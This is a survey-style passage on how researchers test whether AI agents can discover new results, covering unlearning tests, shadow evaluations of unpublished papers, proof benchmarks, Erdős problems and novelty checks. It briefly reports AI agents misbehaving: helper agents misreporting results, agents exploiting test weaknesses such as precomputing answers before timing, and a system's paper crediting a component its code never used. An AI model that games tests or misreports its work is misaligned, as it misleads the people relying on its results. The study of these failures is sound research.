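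Whether a model's result counts as a discovery depends partly on how we define discovery. Leslie (2026), in *Einstein, Churchill, and AI*, complains that arguments about what AI can't do tend to become arguments about definitions. When AI began solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, sceptics who had said it couldn't reason replied that they had meant something else by reasoning. A prediction about a particular test would be harder to revise afterwards.

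### Making a modern model forget

A tester could remove one discovery from a strong modern model instead of training a weak model on old text. *Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025) proposes doing this with unlearning, further training that makes a model lose particular knowledge. The tester would remove a theorem or algorithm along with its paraphrases, the intermediate results that imply it, and any chain of facts that leads to it. After checking that none of this knowledge remained, the tester would give the model basic axioms and tools and ask it to derive the result. A proof checker or hidden tests would mark the answer.

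It is hard to decide how much to remove, because a result follows from the steps of its proof and ultimately from the axioms. If the tester leaves in the last few steps, the model has little to do, but if the tester removes every useful step, the model may no longer know enough mathematics to try. Yang expects the test to be informative whether the model succeeds or fails, but a failure could just mean that the unlearning damaged the model.

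Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, using 20 algorithms and three open models, two with 4 billion parameters and one with 12 billion. They trained each model to give readable answers to questions about an algorithm without revealing how it worked. Then they gave the model programming problems that needed that algorithm or an equally fast alternative. The model could run code and submit several solutions, and a copy of it commented on its failures.

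Before unlearning, two of the models could solve almost all the problems. Afterwards, there were 9 algorithms out of 20 that none of the three models found, even with 128 attempts per model at each one. The table shows how often the largest model, Gemma-4-12B, succeeded with and without hints.

| Algorithm | No hint | General hint | Step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dijkstra's (shortest route) | 88.3% | 95.3% | 100% |
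| Moore's (majority vote) | 0% | 3.1% | 87.5% |
| Knuth–Morris–Pratt (finding a word in a text) | 0% | 3.1% | 85.9% |
| Strassen's (multiplying grids of numbers) | 0% | 0% | 88.3% |
| Average of all 20 | 35.2% | 40.5% | 73.2% |

Moore's algorithm is a useful example because it is short. It finds the item that makes up more than half of a list by storing one candidate and a count. It adds one to the count when the next item matches the candidate and subtracts one when it doesn't. When the count reaches zero, the next item becomes the new candidate. The models could easily write this from a step-by-step description, but none came up with it on its own. In general, though, they did better on the easier algorithms.

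Zhao and colleagues treat these success rates as a rough upper limit on the models' ability to invent the algorithms, since some knowledge probably survived the unlearning. The wording of the problems also helped. One required a method for finding shortest routes whose running time grows with the square of the number of places, so the model knew that such a method existed and how fast it was. But the models' true ability could also be higher than their scores. The training rewarded them for not revealing an algorithm, which might have made them avoid the idea even when they could have worked it out. The team tried to prevent this by leaving programming problems out of the training, and cites the models' success with hints as evidence that they could still program. That success shows they could follow a description of the algorithm, which is easier than producing the idea.

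The team also blocked words connected with an algorithm's name without using unlearning, and included larger models with 27 and 31 billion parameters. Success rates still fell by 19–39%. Part of the drop probably comes from losing a familiar label that helps a model recall the method, but blocking words could also interfere with ordinary reasoning.

### Weak models and helpful hints

A historical model may have seen almost nothing of the answer but be too weak to find it, while a model made to unlearn the answer may be strong but still remember part of it. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. If that model failed to find general relativity, nobody would know whether language models can't make such discoveries or whether this one was too weak. Testers could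 first give it ordinary physics problems from textbooks of the period. If it couldn't solve those, its failure to find relativity would be very weak evidence that language models can't make such discoveries.

When a weak model fails, testers are tempted to give it hints, and they know which ones will work. One precaution would be to take the hints from people who didn't know the answer. For example, a tester could give a model Lord Kelvin's 1900 lecture on two "clouds" over physics instead of a modern list of anomalies. The clouds were the failure to detect the earth's motion through the ether and a problem with how energy is shared among moving particles, and they later led towards relativity and quantum theory. But picking Kelvin's lecture out of all those from 1900 would also rely on hindsight, so the tester should include other scientists' lists of problems, especially those that led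 nowhere.

A more recent cutoff would solve much of the shortage, because there is far more digital text from before 2022 than from before 1931. A large model trained on the pre-2022 text could look for the machine-learning results of 2023. Only a recent cutoff is useful for alignment, since most of the field's experiments are about language models that didn't exist until recently. The obstacle is the cost of training. Zhao and colleagues chose unlearning because they considered retraining a model without the algorithms prohibitively expensive, and a historical model strong enough to represent today's agents would have to be trained from scratch on a similar scale.

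## How do agents perform when the answer exists but is unpublished?

A tester who can't afford to train a model on old text can instead use an answer that people have found but not yet released. The answer can't be in the training text or on the web, which removes the main source of leakage, and the people who found it can mark an agent's attempt. Penadés tested Co-Scientist this way, and Station's matches with concurrent work were unplanned tests of a similar kind. Much of the reasoning behind an unreleased answer may still be public, as it was for Co-Scientist. Agents' results on such tests range from complete failure to near perfection.

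### Two papers and six days

In a shadow evaluation, an agent tries to answer the question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors grade the agent's work. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) introduced the method with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

The Personas paper is close to alignment research. It examines whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control each one by changing the model's weights. This matters for safety because a model's persona affects how likely it is to cheat or take unauthorised actions. The TabPFN paper is about models that make predictions from tables of data. These models can become less accurate without warning when new data differ from the examples they have seen, and the task was to design an alarm that goes off only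 when accuracy falls.

Kirgis and colleagues wrote the questions and tried not to hint at promising methods. For each paper, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had $3,000 to spend on model use, separate credit for graphics processors, and full web access. It could start helper agents and send drafts to AI reviewers. The deadline was originally five days, but they added a sixth when the drafts fell short of the agents' own standard. They also patched a software bug and asked for more readable rewrites.

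The authors gave the Personas attempt a 2 (reject) and the TabPFN attempt a 1 (strong reject) on the conference's six-point scale. Beforehand, the median prediction among twelve collaborators was a 30% chance of at least a weak accept.

The agents did the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Helper agents misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case. The authors thought the agents' opening hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. They were also interested in the Personas agent's finding that training a model on only the style of misaligned answers did not make it misbehave more broadly.

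The agents went wrong when their early ideas ran into difficulty. The Personas agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly using artificial changes to the data, and then argued that no alarm based on the model's internal workings would outperform existing methods. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called this inference "a huge leap".

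The agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the objections the authors later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of designing better experiments. Both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent and a paper over the page limit.

To check whether the agent software was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. This agent did find a real dataset in which conditions had changed. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly trying out ideas, and had little left to properly test the one it chose. It made no new contribution either.

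### What two rejections can support

Two rejections are very weak evidence of an agent's success rate. An agent that could write an acceptable paper on half of all such questions would fail on both of these a quarter of the time. The graders were also co-authors of the study who had already answered the questions in their own way, and they knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement by AI is imminent.

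I would be wrong to dismiss the result on those grounds, though, because the logs are better evidence than the grades.

The study reports that in both main runs, and largely again in the repeat, the agent dropped a promising idea on thin evidence and didn't go back to look for another. It is less clear that people would have done better in the same time, because the original researchers worked for months and the study had no human researchers working to the six-day deadline. The agents also had to hand in a paper, which may have pushed them towards writing up a negative result.

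### Forty-nine calculations out of fifty

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) reports almost the opposite result in theoretical physics. Experts contributed 50 unpublished problems with definite answers that are hard to guess. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (released September 2026) solved 46 without web search and 49 with it, the latter at an average cost of under $3 per problem. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 either way. The lowest score with web search was 21, from the open-weight model GLM 5.3.

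The testers at first thought Astra had got several more problems wrong, but when they consulted the contributors, they found that the errors were in the human solutions. An advantage of using unpublished answers is that the people who worked them out are available to check them again. However, if an expert and an agent had made the same mistake, the testers would have marked the agent's answer correct.

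The problems had new answers, but most relied on existing methods. Contributors often took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed a condition. One problem moves a black-hole calculation from five dimensions to four, and two of the weaker models simply used the published five-dimensional formulas. So an agent can't pass by copying, but it doesn't need a new idea. Some contributors had used AI to help solve their problems, so Chandra and colleagues can't rule out that answers leaked.

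*PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on two sets of problems, one that asked them to derive published results and one with altered conditions. The models solved between 49% and 68% of the first set and between 19% and 74% of the second. The two sets may differ in other ways, but the wider range on the second suggests that models with similar scores on known results can have very different scores on new ones.

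### Ten theorems at a time

The First Proof project does something similar in mathematics. Its founding paper, *First Proof* (2026), argues that an ideal test would use questions that a mathematician encountered in their own research and has solved but not posted online. In February 2026 the organisers released ten such questions, with the answers encrypted, and let anyone try them for a week.

The results were hard to interpret. According to Harvard FAS, some solutions were nearly impossible to check, and it wasn't always clear how much mathematicians had guided the AI. OpenAI's *first proof submissions* acknowledges that people picked the best of a few attempts on some problems.

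In the next round, in June, the organisers ran the systems themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) gave four systems 24 hours to solve ten problems without help. About 30 mathematicians refereed the proofs without knowing which system had written them. For seven of the ten problems, at least one proof was correct or needed only minor revisions. Beforehand, the organisers had tried the problems on several other models, which solved none of the ten, and dropped two candidates that followed too easily from published work. This made the test harder than *TheoPhysEval*, which kept problems that AI could solve.

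Even so, the systems did best on problems that resembled published ones. Richard Schwartz had recently settled a question, open for almost 50 years, about how short a paper Möbius band can be. For First Proof, he posed a variant that the published theorem didn't cover. The problem gave the answer, √3, and asked only for a proof. Three systems solved it by adapting the published proof, and several solutions borrowed its wording without citing it. Schwartz had predicted that a good graduate student who knew the earlier proof could solve the variant fairly quickly, while someone who didn't know it might need years.

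Another problem, about an equation with random noise, is better evidence of originality. The systems had to prove or disprove a claim without knowing whether it was true. The human proof had taken four to five weeks. One system found a correct proof by a different route, and its approach impressed the referees.

First Proof (2026) ran another ten problems in October. GPT-6 Astra solved seven, two more than OpenAI's model had solved in June. ProofCouncil, an academic system that calls Astra and other models many times, solved nine, also two more than before. It cost $1,888, compared with $36 for Astra alone.

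This time, wrong proofs lost marks, to encourage systems to submit nothing if they weren't sure. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Siege, a system running on Claude Opus 5.5, declined five problems and got three of the other five right. Its caution didn't make it more reliable than Astra, which got seven out of ten, though there were too few problems for the difference to mean much.

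### Clear questions or newer models?

GPT-6 Astra is newer than either model in the shadow evaluations, and no model took both tests, so Astra's physics score doesn't show that clear questions are easier. First Proof offers a rough way to separate the effect of the model from the effect of the question. In June, GPT-5.5 Pro solved five of First Proof's ten research problems in mathematics. GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model from the same company, then made no real progress on the TabPFN question. The fields are different, but this suggests that much of the gap comes from the kind of question.

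In a calculation or a proof, it is clear what a finished answer would look like. The TabPFN agent had to decide what data to use, how much evidence was enough and when to start again, and it made those decisions badly. The physics problems were also much shorter than the NeurIPS projects, but length can't be the whole explanation, because an AI system solved the random-noise problem that had taken people weeks.

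Newer models may still do better on open-ended questions. In trial runs for the shadow evaluations, Opus 4.8 produced much worse papers without extended reasoning than with it. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5 on a larger set of papers. But EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers*, from December 2026, reports that none of 135 papers written by AI agents met all of the scientists' criteria.

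### When the data come with the question

Kosmos, a research agent from the company Edison Scientific, did well on open-ended questions a year earlier, but it had more help. Scientists give it a dataset and a broad objective. It then runs many analyses and literature searches in parallel for up to 12 hours and writes up what it finds. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report in *Kosmos* that the agent reproduced three findings from work that was unpublished or available only as a preprint.

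The cleanest case is a finding that was unpublished when Kosmos ran. Researchers had cooled mice by activating certain brain cells and found that the cooling protected the brain from injury. Kosmos received measurements of chemicals in the brains of three groups of mice and had to find changes that might explain the protection. Like the researchers, it concluded that the cooled brains were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA instead of making new ones, which saves energy.

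Mitchener and colleagues point out that the sizes of the chemical changes Kosmos calculated matched the human analysis almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.998. Kosmos also picked out the same process and gave a similar explanation. This is better evidence than the numerical match, because both analyses used the same data and a correct calculation should give nearly the same numbers.

Kosmos also reproduced a finding that humidity during heating strongly affects the performance of a type of solar cell. In the same data, it found that the cells' current fell as solvent vapour increased, which the researchers hadn't reported and later confirmed. The remaining case was a statistical pattern in the connections between nerve cells. A preprint had already described it, so the team repeated the run with models whose training ended before the preprint appeared, and Kosmos found the main patterns again.

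In all three cases, people had already chosen what to measure and collected data that contained the answer. The agents in the shadow evaluations had to find or make their own data, and the authors severely criticised the agents' choices. The Kosmos results are therefore good evidence that an agent can interpret a well-designed experiment, but they provide little evidence about whether it can design one.

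These results are also selected highlights, so they don't give a success rate. Independent scientists checked 102 statements from three Kosmos reports and judged 79.4% of them accurate. The figure was 85.5% for statements based on data analysis, but only 57.9% for statements that combined evidence into an interpretation, which is the kind a new discovery usually depends on.

### Racing cars and card games

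Testers can also get fresh answers from fields where competing experts soon have to reveal their ideas. *Adversarial Fast-Moving Real-World Domains as Test Beds For Benchmarking AI Scientist Capabilities* (ICML 2026) tries this with Formula One. Models suggested design ideas for the 2026 cars, and the testers compared the ideas with 40 innovations that appeared before the season. GPT-5.2 did best, matching 10 of the 40, but it proposed 166 ideas.

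In the paper, models also built decks for the card game Magic: The Gathering from a recently updated set of cards. The cards that models chose most often tended to be the ones professionals adopted. The best deck, from Gemini 3 Flash, included five of the seven new cards used in a deck that came third in a professional tournament.

The paper concludes that models are better at producing ideas than at choosing among them. That fits the Formula One result, but an idea no team used isn't necessarily bad, since teams might have missed it or lacked the money to build it. These fields are attractive mainly because each new season or set of cards supplies new answers without anyone having to write a test.

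### Small tests that wear out

Most unpublished answers are much harder to obtain. A shadow evaluation costs thousands of dollars and takes days of an expert's time per paper, and First Proof needed about 30 referees for ten problems. The resulting numbers are imprecise. Seven correct answers out of ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 35% to 93%, so Astra's improvement on the June score could easily be luck.

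The questions also stop being useful as tests once the answers are published. The Personas paper is already public, and First Proof releases its problems and solutions with each set of results. First Proof plans another round for January 2027, but the new problems may be easier or harder than the old ones. Running an older system on the new problems too would make it easier to tell whether the models had improved.

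Finally, people choose these questions, and they tend to hold back the best ones. Chandra and colleagues advised contributors to publish important results directly instead of submitting them to the test. First Proof accepts only problems with fairly short human proofs, and Abouzaid and colleagues say they have no concrete proposal for testing whether AI can come up with interesting conjectures.

All these questions also have known answers. Without web access, Astra wrongly rejected two of the physics problems as impossible, and the testers could tell because they had the solutions. On an open question, the same claim might be true, and someone would have to work out whether it was.

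## How can anyone tell that an agent's result is new?

When an agent answers an open question, somebody has to check that the answer is correct and that nobody had already found it. The second check can be harder, because an earlier result may exist that the agent's developers don't know about, and they may then mistakenly announce the agent's answer as new. In a rediscovery test, the testers know the earlier result and worry that the agent knows it too.

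### Open problems that people had already solved

The clearest record of this mistake concerns the hundreds of unsolved problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left scattered across his papers. In 2023 Thomas Bloom started a website to collect them. At the end of October 2025, it listed 1,105 problems and marked 685 as open. But "open" on the site roughly means that at least one mathematician had searched the internet for a published solution and found none, as Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*.

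That month, OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten of the open problems. All ten solutions were already published, and GPT-5 had found them by searching the literature. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) describes the work more carefully, listing ten problems with published solutions and ten more with published partial progress. Such searches are useful, because mathematicians have wasted time on problems that others had already solved. But they don't show that GPT-5 could have solved the problems itself.

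In December 2025, Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia, Google DeepMind's research agent for mathematics, on all 700 problems then marked as open. Aletheia's built-in checker passed 212 of its answers. Mathematicians set aside 12 of these as ambiguous and sorted the other 200.

| Verdict | Answers |
|---|---|
| Wrong | 137 |
| Correct, but for a reading of the problem that Erdős didn't intend | 50 |
| Correct, but already solved in the literature | 9 |
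| Correct and apparently new | 4 |

Nine of the problems already had published solutions. Aletheia itself pointed to the published solution for five of them. It worked out its own answers to the other four, and the team later found the published ones. So half of the eight problems that Aletheia solved on its own had been solved before. The other four results are new but modest. Two answer only part of the problem, and a third follows immediately from earlier work. The team's experts thought that none of the four would make a research paper by itself.

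At one stage the team counted nine new results. The number fell as they searched the literature, consulted outside experts and published the study. None of the results they removed had a mathematical error. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of the field, still gives an intermediate count of five.

An earlier solution can go unnoticed for a long time. Aletheia found a simple counterexample for problem 397, and GPT-5.2 Pro and a proof-writing system called Aristotle later found the same one. Someone noticed only afterward that the problem was a variant of a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The answer to problem 1089 was in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, apparently written without knowledge of Erdős's question. A proof-checking program can't catch such duplication, because it tests only whether a proof is valid.

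According to Feng and colleagues, human mathematicians rarely duplicate published results in this way. They think it happens to AI systems because the solutions are so simple that they would have attracted no attention if a person had found them. Confirming that a result is new is easier when the problem is famous. When an AI system disproved an 80-year-old Erdős conjecture in May 2026, many specialists would have known if someone had already done so, but few people were keeping track of problem 397.

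The mathematician Terence Tao started a public wiki to record what AI has contributed to each Erdős problem. According to Scientific American, AI tools had helped get about 100 problems listed as solved since October 2025, mostly by searching the literature. In February 2026, Feng and colleagues counted just ten problems on which language models had produced something new by themselves, including two that the models had only partly solved.

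Problem 728 was one of the ten. Tao called it a milestone because AI had solved it more or less autonomously and nobody had found an earlier solution, although people had found similar results with similar proofs. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes it as a minor problem solved with known methods. Kevin Barreto, who helped produce the result and worked on the Google DeepMind study, stresses that the proof closely follows earlier human arguments.

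Aletheia's answer to problem 397 is still evidence of ability if the agent worked it out unaided. The team read Aletheia's reasoning and found no sign that it had copied the published solution. But Aletheia may have absorbed the solution in training, a risk that Feng and colleagues call "subconscious plagiarism".

### Old methods in new words

In machine learning, an old idea can easily reappear under another name. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to look for the sources of 50 research documents written by language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 36 of them as new proposals, and the other 14 were examples earlier projects had published to show what their systems could do.

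Experts scored 50 AI-generated research proposals from 1 (a completely original method) to 5 (a direct copy of the method in one or two earlier papers). Eighteen proposals ended up with a 4 or 5, and the researchers who wrote the earlier papers confirmed 12 of these scores. One proposal measured a language model's uncertainty with a "resonance graph", which an earlier paper had called a weighted adjacency matrix. Experts in a previous study had reviewed proposals from the same system without noticing this match. On average, they had rated the models' proposals as more novel than people's.

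Gupta and Pruthi told their experts to presume plagiarism, which may have made them too ready to see a match. In four cases, the researchers who wrote the earlier papers lowered a score by at least two points. The experts also did not check any human-written proposals in the same way, so nobody knows how many of those would have scored a 4 or 5.

The scores also don't justify the word "plagiarism". A close match with an earlier paper means the idea isn't new, but the model may have copied it or worked it out independently. *AInstein* counted the same kind of match as a rediscovery.

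### What a novelty score measures

Expert searches are slow, so many research systems score novelty automatically. One approach turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A program can then score a new text by its distance from the closest earlier one:

Novelty = 1 − highest similarity to any earlier text

The similarity is usually the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

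This formula is better at detecting an unusual subject than a new finding. "Accuracy is lowest in the middle" and "accuracy is not lowest in the middle" would probably get similar lists, though the second might be an important new result. A nonsensical proposal might be far from everything and so look new. Jansen, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *CodeScientist*, tried a similar measure to filter out repeated ideas from their own system, but many duplicates still got through.

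The other approach is to have a language model search for earlier papers and then decide whether the idea is new. *The AI Scientist* (2024), which describes an automated research system from the Tokyo company Sakana, includes the instructions for this step. The model can run several searches before it labels an idea "novel" or "not novel", and the instructions say that a search works best if the model can recall the exact name of the paper or its authors. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) includes the same advice. The check is therefore weakest for papers the model can't recall, where a search is most needed.

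Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, tried the AI Scientist on recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products. It labelled all 12 ideas in the test as novel, including two that the researchers had supplied knowing that other people had already proposed them. For one of these, e-fold cross-validation, the database that the AI Scientist searched contained papers using that exact name. It had occasionally rejected an idea in earlier trials, so it didn't approve everything.

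Developers often validate a novelty score by comparing it with ratings from human experts. But a score that agrees with experts may share their mistakes. The experts who weren't looking for a source, for example, had missed the resonance graph. Gupta and Pruthi used a better test, with known answers. They had GPT-4o write disguised versions of 480 published papers and measured how often checkers caught them. When models were given both the copy and its source, they recognised the copy about 89% of the time. When they had to search for the source, the rate fell to 51% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 69% for GPT-4o. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, caught none of the 36 copies it checked.

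The main difficulty was therefore finding the right paper, not comparing it with the proposal. The test included only copies, so it doesn't show how often a checker would reject an original idea. A checker that rejected everything would have scored 100%. GPT-5's work on the Erdős problems suggests that newer models search much better, but Feng and colleagues still found the literature harder to check than the proofs.

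### Nineteen proposed discoveries

Even careful human reviewers may set a low bar for novelty. Jansen and colleagues built CodeScientist, a system that combines ideas from pairs of papers with pieces of working code. They ran it on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to study AI agents in virtual environments such as text-based games. An expert picked 50 promising ideas from about 2,000 it had generated and added brief comments. CodeScientist tried each idea five times and flagged 19 results as possible discoveries.

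Three outside researchers read the papers that the system wrote about these results. In 13 cases, at least two of them rated the work as both reasonably sound and at least incrementally new. One of the developers then read the code, repeated the experiments with more data, and rejected 7 of the 13, leaving 6. Three effects disappeared with the extra data. In another case, the paper credited an agent's success to a graph of its surroundings, but the code never used the graph and chose actions at random.

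The novelty ratings didn't eliminate any of the 19 results, because most of the outside reviewers rated every one as at least incrementally new. That included an agent that the developer later described as partly reinventing a Markov model, a standard statistical tool. The six surviving results are also small advances. One is that a language model's confidence is a poor guide to the accuracy of its predictions about a virtual environment, but other researchers had already found similar effects on other tasks. If a known effect counts as new whenever someone tests it in a new setting, an agent can produce an almost unlimited number of new results.

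### Three novel solutions out of 252

A stricter definition of "new" gives very different results. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on 36 tasks such as speeding up a program or improving a small model. Each task came with working but deliberately poor code, an automatic score and a time limit of 2 to 12 hours. Claude Opus 4.8 then sorted each model's best solution from three attempts at each task, 252 solutions in total, into eight categories.

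The largest group, 111 solutions, combined several known techniques. Another 16 exploited a weakness in the test. For example, one agent worked out how the test generated its million pairs of random strings, calculated all the answers in advance, and looked them up once timing began. Only three solutions used an approach that the team accepted as novel.

A solution counted as novel only if its core idea was clearly outside the task's "standard repertoire", so that a competent practitioner would not recognise it as a known technique. An agent could meet this standard by borrowing a technique from another field, recasting the problem or inventing an algorithm. Skilful use of known techniques didn't qualify, however many the agent combined. Opus 4.8, which judged novelty, had to answer "no" when unsure, and people reviewed every solution it labelled novel.

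These rules could have missed some novel work. The team does not describe a similar review of the solutions that Opus 4.8 had put in other categories, and the rules excluded a novel attempt if the same model scored higher using standard methods. The tasks also gave no credit for originality.

In another respect, the count is too high. One of the three solutions predicted the next video frame by estimating how things were moving and shifting the picture accordingly. Researchers have predicted video frames this way for years, so the approach wasn't new, though it may have been unusual for the task.

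Most human research would probably fail this test. Li and colleagues didn't try it on any, although they could have classified the expert's solution that came with each task. Most of those solutions would probably fail, since an expert writing a reference solution has good reason to use standard methods. Many well-known papers would fail too. *Lost in the Middle* moved one passage and held the others fixed, which any competent experimenter would recognise as a known technique. Its question and result were new. FlashAttention, an influential 2022 method for speeding up language models, split a calculation into blocks and recomputed some values instead of storing them. Both techniques were already established, so a judge at the time might have classed the method as a combination of known techniques.

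The study is therefore good evidence that agents mostly adapted known methods on these tasks, but it provides no evidence that people would have been more original.

### Result, method and explanation

Anyone who claims that an agent's work is new should specify whether they mean the result, the method or the explanation. The AI proof for Erdős problem 281 differs from a solution that later turned up in the literature, so its method may be new even though its result isn't. For problem 728, the result seems to be new but the method mostly isn't.

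A result is new if nobody had already established it. To check this, people have to search for the claim under other names and as a special case of a more general result, and ask specialists who weren't involved. They should report where they looked and correct the record when someone finds an earlier source, as Feng and colleagues did. A false result is especially likely to look new, because nobody else will have found it, so in experimental fields such as alignment they also need to repeat the experiment with more data, as Jansen and colleagues did.

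To check whether a method is new, experts should assume that the idea has an earlier source and try to find it, as Gupta and Pruthi's experts did. They should also check some human work in the same way to learn how much overlap is normal. The developers should then rerun the experiment without the supposedly new part. If an agent combines six known techniques with a new one, and the method works just as well without the new one, its success isn't evidence of a useful new method.

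Explanations need a different check, because a language model can easily produce a plausible new account of almost any result. A new explanation should predict something that existing ones don't, and somebody should test the prediction. The research on subliminal learning included such a test. If an untuned learning rate had caused the original pattern, tuning it should have changed the pattern, and it did. An agent that had been first to propose this explanation and run the experiment would have made a discovery, even though the original pattern was already published.

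## Did systems that rediscovered known results go on to find new ones?

Some did, although the famous rediscoveries and the published new findings often came from different programs. BACON re-derived old laws, and other researchers then built more sophisticated systems and applied some of them to new data (Langley 2024, *Integrated Systems for Computational Scientific Discovery*). Cases where the same system, or a close relative, was used both to rediscover known results and to look for new ones are more useful.

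### Steroids, graphs and yeast

Meta-DENDRAL, which a Stanford team built in the 1970s, is the clearest early case. It learned rules for interpreting mass spectra. A mass spectrometer breaks molecules into charged fragments and records their masses, and a chemist who knows which bonds tend to break can infer the molecule's structure from those masses. Given molecules of known structure and their spectra, the program identified which breaks could have produced the recorded masses, then searched for features that the breaking bonds had in common.

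Its developers first tried it on amines and oestrogen-like steroids, and it recovered the rules chemists already had. It then produced rules for several classes of ketoandrostanes, another family of steroids, where none had been published. The team published the new rules in 1976, and *Computer science research on scientific discovery* (Valdes-Perez, 1996) lists them as an early example of a machine discovery in a scientific journal.

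Here the rediscovery test was a good guide to how the program would do on a new problem, but that problem was very similar to the old one. Chemists supplied the same kind of data, the same vocabulary for describing bonds and the same rough theory of which breaks were plausible, and only the molecules changed. The program combined the concepts it was given and couldn't invent others, so its success with amines was little evidence that it could do a different kind of chemistry.

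Graffiti, a program by the mathematician Siemion Fajtlowicz, makes conjectures about graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. A typical conjecture is that one property of a graph never exceeds another. For example, Graffiti conjectured that in any connected graph, the average distance between two points is at most the independence number, the size of the largest set of points with no two joined. Four points joined in a row have an average distance of about 1.67 and an independence number of 2. The mathematician Fan Chung proved the conjecture in 1988.

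*Discovery Tools For Science Apps* reports that the program tests each conjecture it generates against a file of varied graphs and drops it if any graph is a counterexample. The program also postpones a conjecture that seems to follow from an earlier one that nobody has refuted.

Graffiti, a program that makes conjectures about graphs, seems to have skipped the rediscovery stage. Fajtlowicz emailed its conjectures to mathematicians, who judged the program by what they could prove or refute. Graffiti keeps a database of its old conjectures to avoid repeating them, but this can't stop it from repeating someone else's theorem. People also chose the graph properties and supplied all the proofs. A conjecture isn't yet a correct result, so each discovery took both the program and a mathematician.

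Adam was a robot scientist, a system that proposes hypotheses and runs the experiments to test them. OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* explains that such systems examine each result, update the probabilities of their hypotheses and repeat until they run out of resources or only one theory fits the evidence. In 2004 Ross King and colleagues tested a forerunner of Adam on yeast genes whose roles in making certain amino acids were already known. The forerunner chose experiments about as well as people did.

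Adam then looked for the genes behind enzymes that yeast evidently has but that nobody had matched to a gene. It proposed 20 matches for 13 enzymes and tested them by growing strains of yeast that each lacked one gene. In 2009 the team reported that the experiments supported 12 matches with no earlier evidence. For another six, the team found good evidence in the literature that was missing from Adam's database. These accidental rediscoveries helped show that the method worked.

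People had given Adam a model of yeast metabolism, a gene database and a standard type of experiment, and they confirmed some of its findings by hand. Its problem was narrow, like Meta-DENDRAL's, and its earlier test closely resembled the real task. King and colleagues also reported how many hypotheses Adam had tested, so readers can calculate that 60% were both new and supported, a calculation that few reports of machine discoveries allow.

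### What people contributed

Langley (1998), in *The Computer-Aided Discovery of Scientific Knowledge*, reviewed seven new computer-aided discoveries from the scientific literature and the part that people played in each. Langley identified five steps at which a program's developers or users can influence what it finds, and recommended such help as the best way to use the software, though earlier critics had treated it as a kind of cheating.

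Valdes-Perez (1995), in *Some Recent Human-Computer Discoveries in Science and What Accounts for Them*, looked for a common pattern in computer-aided discoveries in biology, chemistry and physics, and concluded that each involved a new representation of the task, often with parts taken from elsewhere in science. One of the programs, Mechem, finds steps by which a chemical reaction might happen. It builds the steps from basic principles instead of choosing them from a catalogue of common reactions, so it can propose explanations that chemists overlooked. It reports the simplest explanations first, and the chemist adds constraints until all the remaining ones seem plausible.

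Critics of BACON complained that its developers had done the hard part by choosing the representation. If Valdes-Perez is right, a good representation was also what mattered most in the new discoveries, and people had designed it. A rediscovery test that gives the system a good representation would therefore leave out that step.

Valdes-Perez didn't think that human help discredited a program, any more than having co-authors discredits a scientist. The same essay argues that all science relies on problems that somebody has already solved, so it is unfair to object that a program didn't choose its own variables. This is a reasonable defence of the programs as research tools. But people who hope to automate research want to know what a system would find without human help, and these programs provide little evidence about that.

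### AlphaEvolve's two rates

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, allows a more direct comparison because a single system was run on many problems with known records. Its language models rewrite a computer program, an automatic evaluator scores the program's output, and the best versions become the starting points for the next round. If the problem is to fit as many spheres as possible around a central one, the evaluator checks that none overlap and counts them.

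Google DeepMind reported that it tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. The system matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. It therefore did at least as well as the best known result on about 95% of the problems, and improved on it in about 21% of those cases.

One in five is not a reliable general rate for turning rediscoveries into discoveries. Some of the records may be impossible to beat, and nobody knows how many. On other problems, the language models may have remembered the known construction rather than rediscovered it. The improvements also vary in importance. In one, AlphaEvolve raised the number of equal spheres known to fit around a central one in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593.

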